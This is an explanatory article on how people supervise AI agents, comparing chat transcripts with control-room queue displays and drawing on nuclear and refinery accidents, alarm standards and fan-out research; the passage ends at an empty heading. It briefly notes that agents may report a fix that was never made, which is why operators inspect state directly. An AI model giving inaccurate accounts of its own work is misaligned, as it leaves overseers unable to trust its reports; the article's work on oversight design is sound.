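# Supervising AI agents: control-room displays and chat transcripts

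## What an operator has to see and do

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a set of files. People give agents work that takes minutes to hours, and they often start several runs at once. An operator stays responsible for that work and has to notice when a run goes wrong and step in. The operator may be the end user who typed the request, a developer, or an employee whose job is to watch. Most agent products give the operator a chat window that fills up with the agent's messages and actions. Power stations, refineries and other plants with long experience of automation instead use displays that show the current condition of many processes at once and mark the ones that need attention.

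Suppose an events organiser starts four runs at nine and comes back at five past ten. One reconciles supplier invoices, one cleans up a contact list, one drafts a conference programme from speakers' emails, and one looks for a venue for a dinner in May. The invoice run has finished. The contact run is still running, but it has repeated the same failed login for twenty minutes. The programme run has finished with two speakers in the wrong slots. The venue run stopped 38 minutes ago to ask permission to send an email. The organiser knows none of this yet, has a call in five minutes, and must decide which run to open first.

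### The steps of supervision

The operator's task has five steps: know the state of each run, notice a problem, diagnose it, choose an intervention, and confirm that the intervention worked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop for overseeing AI systems in general, in which an overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then monitors the effects. Confirmation deserves its own step with agents because an agent will often report that it has fixed a problem, and the operator can easily accept the report without checking the fix.

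An operator has to know whether each run is working, waiting, finished or stuck, how long it has been in that state, and what it has changed so far. Activity alone is a poor guide to this. The contact run produces new messages every few seconds, so it looks healthier than the venue run, which has produced none since 9.27.

To notice a problem, the operator needs something to compare the run with, such as the original request, a rule or the usual length of such a job. She also needs uncertainty cues, which are signals that a result, step or assumption may be wrong or was never checked. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which a person gathers cues until the evidence warrants action. They name three preconditions: the cue has to be available in time, the person has to pick it out from everything else on the screen, and she has to interpret it correctly. In a long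 trace, the cue will often be available but go unnoticed because it is on a page that nobody reaches.

To diagnose a failure, an operator needs the agent's history. The organiser can see that the login fails, but the cause may be something the agent did an hour earlier, such as changing a setting or misreading an instruction. She needs to see the first failure more than the fiftieth, along with what happened just before it. Gaube and colleagues point out that cues can arise far from the point of failure, and that overseers then need a clear mapping from the cues to the failure.

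Before the organiser can choose an intervention, she has to know her options (answer a question, correct the instruction, take over, pause, stop, undo), what each would cause, and how long she has. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a working group on autonomous driving considered a remote overseer whom vehicles contact in critical situations. The group wanted each request to include the type of vehicle, its location, the reason for the request and the possible courses of action. An operator needs much the same information when an agent requests permission: which run sent the request, how far it has got, why it stopped, and what will happen if she approves or refuses.

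Confirmation depends on state inspection, which means looking directly at what the agent has changed (the file, the web page, the account) instead of relying on its report. If the agent writes that the login now works and the contacts are clean, the organiser has to check the login and the contact list to confirm it.

### One run on two displays

A transcript interface shows an agent's trace in order, usually as a chat that the operator scrolls through. The trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and results. Here is the venue run in that form, cut down to its main events. A real trace would include the text of every page the agent opened.

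| Time | Entry in the trace |
|---|---|
| 09.02 | Request: find three venues for 80 people on 14 May, under £6,000 each, and enter them in the shared spreadsheet |
| 09.05 | Agent opens venue A's website and records a price of £5,400 |
| 09.11 | Agent opens venue B's website; the price page fails to load three times |
| 09.14 | Agent finds a 2024 brochure for venue B and records a price of £5,100 |
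| 09.20 | Agent opens venue C's website and records a price of £5,800 |
| 09.26 | Agent writes three rows to the shared spreadsheet |
| 09.27 | Agent drafts an email asking venue B to hold the date, and requests permission to send it |

A control-room interface starts from the current state of all the processes and adds alarms, queues and controls. At 10.05 the same morning might look like this:

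| Run | State | Needs from operator | Changed so far | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | Waiting, 38 min | Permission to email venue B | 3 spreadsheet rows | None |
| Contacts | Working | Nothing | 140 records | Same step repeated for 20 min |
| Programme | Finished | Review | 1 document | None |
| Invoices | Finished | Review | 1 spreadsheet | None |

The second table is a queue view, a list of runs ordered by status, urgency or waiting time. The organiser can use it to answer her first question in a few seconds. She could also answer it from four chat windows, but she would have to open each one and find her place, and the stuck login would still look like work in progress. Clicking the venue row should take her to a pending-review surface, where actions, plans or finished work wait for a decision, with the evidence needed to make it.

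The tidy display can leave out that evidence. The venue row has no warning because nobody who built the display thought to check the age of a price. If she approves the email from the queue, she asks for a date at venue B based on a brochure from 2024. The transcript records the source of the price in the entry for 9.14, and it also includes the failed page loads that explain why the agent used it. The transcript therefore preserves evidence that no designer foresaw a need for, but the operator has to find it. The control-room display saves her that search only for problems its designers foresaw. A warning for old sources would make this fault visible on the display, but it would still miss other faults that the designers hadn't foreseen.

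Neither display shows that speakers were misplaced. The queue lists the programme as finished, and the trace shows an agent reading emails and filling slots in an orderly way. An operator can find the error only by comparing the document with the emails.

Products can combine the two families, and a sensible one would let the operator go from a row in the queue to the matching part of the trace. The practical disagreement is about which display should come first. Having many agents to supervise favours the control room, since forty transcripts take roughly ten times as long to read as four. But a control room can also overload the operator during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can act on them.

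There is little direct evidence on whether control-room displays or chat transcripts work better for supervising AI agents. Langer and colleagues report on a seminar held in mid-2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, where participants discussed dashboards, alerts and tracking a system's history. One group suggested that AI systems used in psychotherapy might need a control room from which staff could watch and enter patients' conversations. Participants also proposed comparing interface designs as a way to evaluate oversight, but the report contains no such comparison, so the case for either type of interface has to draw on neighbouring fields.

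### What earlier automation taught

Engineers call the organiser's position "supervisory control". Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, used the term for arrangements in which people give a computer instructions from time to time and continually receive information from it, while the computer runs the moment-to-moment control of the task. It takes two common forms. In one, the process runs by itself and a person checks on it and adjusts it when necessary. In the other, the machine carries out an instruction, reports and waits for the next one. Agents shift between the two within a single run. In the venue run, the agent worked alone for 25 minutes and then waited for instructions. An operator who assumes that an agent will keep running by itself will not notice when it has stopped to wait.

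Such a supervisor needs situation awareness. Mica Endsley's model, the most widely cited, divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean for one's goals, and anticipating what comes next. In the venue run, perception is seeing that the run is waiting. Understanding is knowing that it is waiting on an email about a venue whose price came from an old brochure. Anticipation is realising that the venue may hold the date and then quote more than the budget allows. A queue view provides the first level almost automatically. The other two require the request and the evidence side by side, so a status board can look good and still support only perception.

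Critics have objected that situation awareness can be a circular explanation. An investigator infers from a bad decision that the person had lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the decision. The objection applies to explanations given after an accident, but less so when the three levels are used as a checklist for a display, because a designer can ask an operator what a run will do if approved and check the answer.

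Good information does not help an operator who has stopped looking for it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) explains that telling people to pay attention is a weak remedy because the bias is most likely with systems that work well, when it is rational to turn to other tasks. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes entrenched, which the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness". People with too little trust in a system, or too much in themselves, make the opposite mistake and override correct outputs.

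The order in which an operator sees information matters. Sterz and colleagues discuss anchoring, in which seeing a system's answer makes people selectively aware of facts that agree with it. Their example is a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending. Making people think about a case for themselves before they decide seems to partly counter the effect, though they then accept the system less readily. The discussion includes no tests of agents, but a trace that ends in an agent's confident summary or a row marked "finished, no warnings" looks a lot like an anchor. An operator could reread the original request and open the result before reading either.

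In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave people to do the rest and to take over when the automation fails. These interventions are the hardest, and operators have had the least practice at them because the machine does the ordinary work that builds skill. An organiser who has not reconciled an invoice by hand for a year will be slower to see that a reconciliation is wrong. Monitoring does not make up for the lost practice. Gaube and colleagues note that oversight often means long stretches of passive watching, and that people are poor at staying vigilant through them.

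How much of this applies to agents is debatable. The Dagstuhl group on human factors spoke of "old human factors wine in a new bottle", and Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg told the same seminar that many supposedly new oversight problems are not so new. Gaube and colleagues accept that earlier work applies, but argue that the scale, complexity and opacity of current systems require new forms of oversight. They add that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting models or agents.

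Both positions can be right about different steps. Inattention and loss of skill come from the person, so they should carry over from control rooms to supervising agents. The instruments differ more. A plant's pressure gauge gives a reading that does not depend on how the controller describes the pressure. Tool results in an agent's trace resemble gauge readings, but they are mixed in with messages and reasoning that the supervised agent wrote.

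### Four conditions, and the European rule

The Dagstuhl report combines these points into four conditions on the overseer: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues had defined these conditions a year earlier, starting from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. They claim that a person oversees effectively if and only if all four hold to a sufficient degree.

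*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the system is doing, the risks, the available interventions and their effects to make a decision. The organiser, for example, needs to know how old the price is but does not need the text of venue B's website.

*Causal power* means that some available action would change the outcome. Sterz and colleagues rule out "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. With agents, even a working stop button gives no causal power over an email if it appears only after the email has been sent. Choice also affects how overseers see their own part in the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of oversight that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had one. These self-reports suggest that people with nothing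 to decide stop regarding the outcome as theirs, but they do not show how well people would have prevented the crash.

*Self-control* is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through, which includes keeping one's attention on the job. In Sterz and colleagues' example, overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A steady stream of requests can also wear attention down, as in approval fatigue, where a person scrutinizes permission prompts less as they answer many similar ones.

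*Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the overseer's job properly. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflict when one person both uses a system's output and oversees it, as with a hiring manager who must guard against unfairness while also filling posts with the strongest candidates. Almost every end user of an agent has this conflict. The organiser, for example, wants the venue booked, but every check delays it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interface design, says designers may not be able to prevent conflicting interests or ill intent, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

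The framework is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition a given setting requires. It is most useful for identifying which condition is missing. A transcript may offer plenty of epistemic access in principle but be so long that it undermines the operator's self-control. A control-room display with large buttons may provide causal power, but its summaries may be too thin for the operator to know how to use it. The worst outcome Gaube and colleagues describe is that poor design makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

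European law turns some of these ideas into duties. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that covers uses such as screening job applicants but would not normally cover a search for a dinner venue. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply such a system so that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

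- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The article calls for "appropriate human-machine interface tools" without specifying their form, so either family of display could qualify. Before the Act's final adoption, Sterz and colleagues objected that the list mixes very concrete demands (a stop button) with vague ones (proper understanding) and omits any understanding of the system's inputs. The wording has not changed, so the objection still applies. For agents, the least settled phrase may be "safe state". A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but an agent that halts after changing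 140 of 300 contact records leaves the database in two formats. The Dagstuhl group on hiring systems listed defining a safe state as an unsolved problem for systems that do not run in real time.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of their use, such as those in hiring. For systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, the Act's list of EU product-safety laws, the date is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

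## Alarms and overview displays in industrial control rooms

The status table in the venue example is modeled on displays in industrial control rooms. Engineers wrote many of the current rules for these displays after accidents in which operators misread the state of the plant despite having plenty of signals.

### Three Mile Island: the command and the valve

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water at high pressure. It opened correctly when the pressure rose but failed to close when the pressure fell, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported that October, found that the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent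 the signal to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Other instruments showed signs of a leak, but the operators did not act on them. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level and feared the system was filling up, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that without this cut the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open.

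The light was therefore one cause among several. A better indicator would have corrected the operators' false belief about the valve, but they would still have had a bad rule about the water level. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also interfered with the emergency cooling. The manufacturer and the regulator investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

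More than 100 alarms went off early in the Three Mile Island accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the control room had recognised this danger but never resolved it. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The alarms were of little use to the operators even on ordinary days. A shift supervisor testified to the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 lit.

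The control room also had something close to a transcript, a computer printer that listed the alarms. It fell behind events and at one point jammed, losing part of the record. A separate data recorder, which the manufacturer had installed temporarily for the plant's startup and never removed, preserved a large amount of information that later helped investigators. They had months to study it, but the operators had to act within minutes, and no chronological list could have helped them much at that speed.

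After the accident, the US nuclear regulator required plants to show the position of relief valves directly. Designers of agent displays can easily repeat the original fault. For example, the organiser's queue might change to "email sent" as soon as the agent she has approved to email venue B calls its email tool. If the mail server then rejects the message, she will wait for a reply to an email the venue never received. The display would have to check the mail account to show whether the email was sent, rather than only that the agent gave the command to send it.

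### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven in Wales exploded on 24 July 1994. A thunderstorm had upset the plant that morning, and operators spent about five hours trying to steady it. Meanwhile, liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. It spilled over into the flare system, the pipework that carries waste gas away to be burnt, and a corroded pipe there gave way. About 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and ignited, and the explosion injured 26 people.

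The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), counted 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators handling them had split the work perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists several failures that resemble those at Three Mile Island. The control system indicated that a valve was open when it was shut. Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and their screen graphics gave no overview of the process. HSE also criticised poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down.

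Better alarms alone might not have saved the refinery. The operators needed to see that more liquid was entering part of the plant than was leaving it, and none of their screens showed the two quantities together. HSE recommended overview displays that include such balances where appropriate. It also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

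### What counts as an alarm

Industry bodies responded to the general problem with written guidance. EEMUA, a British-based association of companies that use engineering equipment, published its guide to alarm systems, Publication 191, in 1999. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adapted ISA's standard into an international one, IEC 62682, and published the second edition, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, in 2022. Unlike EEMUA's guide, which contains only advice, the IEC standard contains mandatory requirements.

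ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) defines an alarm as an audible or visible signal of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". This excludes conditions that operators only need to know about. Donald Dunn and Nicholas Sands, who chair the committee responsible for ISA's alarm standard, explain in *How to Solve Common Problems with Industrial Alarm Systems* that engineers often use alarms just to make operators aware of something, which teaches operators to ignore alarms. They would put such conditions on a separate list of "alerts".

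Alarms multiplied partly because they became easier to add. ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by a company that sells control systems and consults on alarms, notes that until the 1970s each alarm took up space on a physical panel, so somebody had to justify it. On a modern system, an engineer can add one with a click. Developers of agent software can just as easily turn any event in a trace into a notification, but each notification takes up some of the operator's attention.

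The remedy is a laborious review called "rationalisation". For each possible alarm, engineers record the probable cause, the action an operator should take, and what will happen if the operator does nothing. If the operator has no action to take, the condition should not trigger an alarm. Dunn and Sands say that plants commonly remove half of their alarms this way, but that the aim is to have the right alarms, not simply fewer.

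The review also changes priorities. Many engineers had given an alarm a higher priority the further a reading strayed from its normal range, and some control systems had this rule built in. Dunn and Sands base priority on how soon the operator must act and on the "operator-preventable consequence", the difference between the outcome if the operator responds and the outcome if she doesn't. When some sites applied a consistent method, they changed 80% of their priorities, mostly to lower ones. ABB shows a pyramid in which about 80% of alarms have the lowest priority, 15% the next, 5% the one above that, and fewer than 1% the highest.

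By the same rule, the organiser should open the venue run first. It looks normal, but a delay could lose her the date. The contact run's failed logins are the most noticeable abnormality on her screen, though another ten minutes of them may do no harm.

Even well-chosen alarms can go off many at a time, because one fault causes others. When a pump stops, the flow drops, then the pressure, then the level in the next tank, and each may have its own alarm. ISA-18.2 allows for "designed suppression", in which the control system silences alarms under conditions that engineers set in advance. For instance, it could silence the low-flow alarm while the pump's alarm is active. Operators can also "shelve" an alarm, which silences it until the system restores it, and staff can take one out of service under an administrative procedure. All three methods can hide a real problem. Dunn and Sands say that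 plant staff often discover uncontrolled suppression only after an accident, when they ask why no alarm sounded.

### How many alarms one person can handle

The standards count alarms per operator because the limit is how many alarms a person can handle. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering derives an acceptable rate from the time an operator needs to deal with an alarm, from detecting it to confirming that the response worked. At one alarm every ten minutes, operators generally have enough time to do this with little effect on their other duties.

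The published figures for alarm floods follow the same reasoning. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of a flood.

| Measure, per operator | Published figure | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate, very likely acceptable | Fewer than 6 an hour | Dunn and Sands |
| Average rate, about the maximum manageable | 12 an hour | Dunn and Sands |
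| Average rate, very likely too demanding | More than 30 an hour | Dunn and Sands |
| Peak after an upset, in both IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191 | Fewer than 10 in the first 10 minutes | ABB |
| Time spent in alarm floods, in IEC 62682 | Less than 1% | ABB |
| End of a flood | Fewer than 5 in 10 minutes | IChemE |

ABB took its figures from editions that IEC and EEMUA have since replaced. EEMUA (2024) is now on its fourth edition.

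Real plants have often far exceeded these targets. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendation of 144 alarms a day with averages of 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. The gap was wider at peak times, when the industries averaged between 180 and 350 alarms in ten minutes against a recommended 10. The operators at Milford Haven received about 250 in ten minutes, which was close to normal for these industries when something went wrong.

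The target rates are approximate. Dunn and Sands acknowledge that not everyone agrees with the rates, and that they vary with the type of process and the complexity of the response. Chemical Engineering suggests that an operator may manage ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* also advises companies to consider more than the number of alarms. Even six alarms an hour can be too many for an operator if each has an obscure cause.

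### From the whole plant to one valve

When an alarm goes off, the operator needs a display to see what is happening. The old physical panels showed everything at once, and ABB says that operators could diagnose faults on them by recognising patterns. Computer screens replaced this overview with what ABB calls a "moving window", which shows the process one page at a time, so a fault can develop on a page that nobody has open.

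Designers responded by arranging the pages in a hierarchy. ISA's standard for operator displays, ISA-101, describes four levels:

- Level 1 is an overview of everything the operator is responsible for, with the main measurements, their recent trends and the most important alarms.
- Level 2 covers one unit of the plant, such as a distillation column, and is where the operator does most routine work.
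- Level 3 shows the detail of a piece of equipment, such as a pump with its valves and interlocks (automatic devices that block or stop a dangerous operation).
- Level 4 holds diagnostic information and supporting material such as procedures.

The operator keeps the overview in sight and opens more detailed displays when something on it looks wrong. Milford Haven had the detailed displays but no overview. An agent product with only transcripts also lacks an overview. A full hierarchy would start with a queue view as the overview, followed by a single run, a step in that run, and the raw result of a tool call.

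The usefulness of an overview display depends on what its designer chooses to put on it. Any sensible overview of the Three Mile Island reactor would have included the water level in the pressurizer, but that was the measurement that misled the operators. They needed to see it in relation to the pressure, which was falling while the level rose.

### Displaying what the process must obey

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed a method for showing such relations, which they called "ecological interface design". Their 1992 paper divides events into three kinds. Operators handle familiar events from experience. Designers anticipate some unfamiliar events and can supply alarms or procedures for them. Vicente and Rasmussen thought that the greatest threat to safety came from events that were unfamiliar to operators and that designers had not anticipated. Designers can't write alarms for these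 events, but they can display the laws that the process follows when it is working normally, so that operators can see a fault when the process departs from them.

Take a tank with a pipe in and a pipe out. The rule it must obey is:

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

If 10 litres of water a second flow into a tank and 7 flow out, the volume in the tank must rise by 3 litres a second. A conventional display might show the two flows and the volume as separate numbers beside a drawing of the tank. An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the outflow and join their ends with a line, so that the slope of the line shows how fast the volume should be rising. If the line slopes but the volume doesn't change, water is going somewhere it shouldn't, or an instrument is wrong. The operator can see the mismatch whether the cause is a cracked weld, an open drain or a faulty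 sensor, even if the designer anticipated none of these faults.

The designer describes the plant at five levels of abstraction to find the relations worth drawing. The top level is the plant's purpose, such as supplying water at a set temperature. The next four, in descending order, are the balances of mass and energy, general functions such as heating and pumping, the equipment that performs them, and the equipment's location and appearance. Moving down the levels shows how the plant achieves something, and moving up shows why a component matters.

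Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente compared two displays in the 1990s using a simulated plant that heated water in two tanks. Six people operated it for about an hour on most weekdays for six months, completing more than 200 trials. Three used a conventional display, which showed the equipment and the target values. The other three used an ecological display, which added the mass and energy balances. On ordinary trials the two groups took about the same time on average, but the group with the conventional display was less consistent and still had occasional very slow trials after months of practice. When the experimenters introduced faults, the group with the ecological display detected them faster and diagnosed them more accurately.

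Six people is a very small sample, and the simulated plant was far simpler than a refinery. The experimenters also found that people using the ecological display could learn how the process worked if they thought about its feedback, but could finish with shallow knowledge if they reacted only to the look of the graphics.

In 2008, Burns and colleagues ran a more realistic test with licensed nuclear operators in a full power plant simulator. They compared ecological displays with traditional ones and with a more modern, non-ecological design. The ecological displays improved situation awareness on two measures, but mainly while operators were detecting a problem, and only in scenarios for which they had no procedure. This fits the theory, since a procedure already contains the designer's knowledge of the fault. It also means that a company should not expect an ecological display to improve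 routine work much.

### Where the comparison with a plant breaks down

A refinery has a fixed list of variables. Its engineers know the pressure each vessel can withstand, and they can justify spending weeks reviewing alarms because the equipment will run for decades. The venue search, by contrast, lasts one morning. Nobody has measured how many websites an agent normally opens to find three venues, and no number separates a good shortlist from a poor one. If control-room methods work only where "normal" has been measured, they may be of little use to the organiser.

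The contrast between industrial plants and agent work is real but easy to overstate. At Three Mile Island, the operators had a measured variable with a specified normal level, and they damaged the reactor by trying to maintain that level. Some agent work is also quite repetitive. A company whose agents process thousands of similar insurance claims can measure how long a claim usually takes, how often the agents ask for help and how large the payments are.

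Lessons about the operator's limited time and attention carry over to supervising agents. The display should still raise an alarm only when she must act, and rank alarms by what her response can prevent. It should also count her total load across all runs, because four agents that each send a manageable number of permission prompts can together overload her.

The target of six alarms an hour does not apply directly to agents' requests, because some requests take much longer to handle than others. Approving the reading of a file may take three seconds, while checking venue B's price properly may take ten minutes. The same reasoning can still be used to set a limit based on the time the supervisor has. If the organiser needs four minutes to check a typical request and can spare twenty minutes an hour, she can answer five an hour, however many agents are running.

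Lessons about the process apply less consistently to agents. A display can set limits on measurements available for any run, such as elapsed time, money spent, records changed or the number of times a step has repeated. The warning on the contact run is of this kind. Such limits will help operators detect agents that are stuck or spending too much, but an agent that makes a mistake quickly and cheaply will stay within them.

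Ecological design can be adapted to agent tasks in which a correct result must obey a rule. After the contact list has been cleaned, every original record should be accounted for as kept, merged or deleted. The invoices and payments should balance. A display could show these totals side by side, and the organiser would notice a discrepancy even if nobody had foreseen its cause. For the conference programme, the display could check that every speaker appears exactly once. The two misplaced speakers would pass that check because each appears once, though in the wrong slot. Venue B's old price would also pass a check against the £6,000 limit. Such checks can reveal errors but rarely confirm that a result is correct, and an open-ended task such as drafting a speech may have hardly any rules to check.

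Suppressing alarms needs particular care. Engineers can hide a low-flow alarm when a pump stops because they know the stopped pump causes the low flow. A display for agents can safely collapse fifty identical failed logins into a single warning with a count and a link to the first. If it also groups errors that merely look alike, it may hide one with a different cause, and supervisors have no equivalent of a plant's piping diagram to check which errors are related.

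Plants also have interlocks, which act without waiting for the operator and do not depend on knowing what a good result looks like. Dunn and Sands assume that the interlocks work when judging how much an alarm matters. An organiser could set similar limits on her agents, such as a spending cap or a block on emailing anyone outside the company. Like HSE's recommendation after Milford Haven, these limits would keep the worst outcomes from depending on whether somebody reads a warning in time. But a block on outside email would also stop the legitimate message to venue B, so she would have to allow exceptions, and somebody would have to judge each request.

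## One operator, many vehicles: how many can a person supervise?

The organiser has time for at most five requests an hour. To work out how many agents she can supervise, she also has to know how often each one will need her. Robotics researchers began working on the same problem in the early 2000s, when it took several people to control one drone and military planners wanted one person to control several. They call the number of machines one operator can supervise while keeping the machines' performance acceptable *fan-out*.

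### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time (NT), how long it performs acceptably without attention. When its performance drops too far, the operator has to step in. Interaction time (IT) is how long she needs to restore acceptable performance, including the time to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.

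Each robot therefore repeats a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and it occupies the operator for IT of that cycle. Olsen and Goodrich called the share of her attention that a robot takes up its "robot attention demand":

attention demand = IT / (NT + IT)

If all the robots are alike, the most she can serve is one divided by that share:

fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose each of the organiser's agents works for 20 minutes before it needs her, and she then spends 4 minutes on it. Fan-out is 20/4 + 1, or 6, because while one agent works she has time to deal with five others.

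This schedule keeps her busy all the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seventy per cent of a 24-minute cycle is about 17 minutes, enough for four agents.

Designers can raise fan-out by making machines more independent or interactions shorter. *Plan or not* (2014), a study of a simulated search-and-rescue task, calculated a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. By the formula above, the first robot takes up 60% of an operator's time and the second 43%. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) treats the operator's free time as dependent on both the robot's autonomy and its interface design.

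Careless reviews can also raise the fan-out calculated by the formula. If the organiser cuts each review from 4 minutes to 2, fan-out rises from 6 to 11. But fan-out counts only machines that perform acceptably, so she gains nothing if the shorter reviews let more mistakes through. A clearer display and a hasty glance both reduce interaction time, so timing the reviews isn't enough to tell which one made them shorter.

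Interactions are also hard to time, because part of each one is thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measured how many robots people could operate and how long each robot stayed active, then used the equation to calculate the effort of interacting. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), their studies of people directing simulated robots in a search found diminishing returns beyond about eight robots. Olsen and Wood expected that number to depend heavily on the task, and the 2014 work suggested that some tasks have no such plateau.

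### Adding the time that machines wait

The original formula assumes that the operator moves instantly to whichever robot needs her. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, objected that it also ignores false alarms, which take up time without improving any robot's performance. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, wanted a set of measures that would capture the whole team's limits and help designers decide how many robots to include and how autonomous to make them.

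Cummings and Mitchell revised the formula itself by adding two delays. In the first, a machine waits in a queue while the operator deals with another. In the second, it waits because she has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs her. With WT as the total of these waiting times, the formula becomes:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The same agents have 20 minutes of neglect time and 4 of interaction time. If each run also waits 3 minutes in the queue, and the organiser needs 3 minutes to re-read the context of a run she last looked at an hour ago, fan-out falls to 20/(4 + 3 + 3) + 1, or 3. Cummings and Mitchell would count the re-reading as interaction time, since the operator has already noticed the problem by then, but the total is the same.

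A delay in noticing requests can reduce fan-out much more. If she took 38 minutes to notice every request, as she did with the venue run's, on top of the other delays, fan-out would fall to 1.4.

A queue view should shorten the time it takes to notice a waiting agent, and a review surface should shorten the time spent re-reading. Agents will still have to wait in a queue with any display, because a person can solve only one complex problem at a time.

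Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit. They do not claim that it predicts exactly how many machines somebody can control.

### Twelve people and four drones

To test the effect of these delays, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people, nine of them military officers or officers in training. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy targets within set times. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, but the operator had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Everybody completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required replanning and one with 13.

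The experimenters also varied the planning display. Three people used each version:

- a text table of each drone's schedule, with the next expected action
- a coloured timeline of the schedule
- the timeline with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

The software recorded three kinds of delay.

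| Delay | What the experimenters timed | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | From selecting a drone with a problem to sending it a solution | 81.5 seconds |
| Queue | A drone waiting while the operator finished with another | 35.0 seconds |
| Lost awareness | A drone needing attention while the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 seconds |

Most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed, 63% in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The heavier workload significantly increased both the time problems went unnoticed and the time they waited in the queue, but it had no significant effect on interaction time, the time operators spent on a problem once they had started on it.

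When Cummings and Mitchell put the delays into their formula, the estimated capacity in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. It fell by 36% even with automatic arming and firing, so operators who mainly had to veto actions still lost track of some drones.

The display with warnings of busy periods did badly. In the harder session, its users left drones in the queue longer than users of the automatic version did. When they had no specific task, they kept trying to fix predicted busy periods and neglected drones that already needed them. Operators supervising AI agents could do the same if their control room gave them an attractive planning tool and a stream of suggestions.

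The experiment offers little evidence that a graphical display is enough by itself. People using the timeline took about as long over each interaction as people using the text table, and the improvement came with the two more automated versions. But with three people per display, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The simulation also ran several times faster than a real mission, so the relative size of the delays is more informative than the number of seconds.

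### Permission requests as a queue

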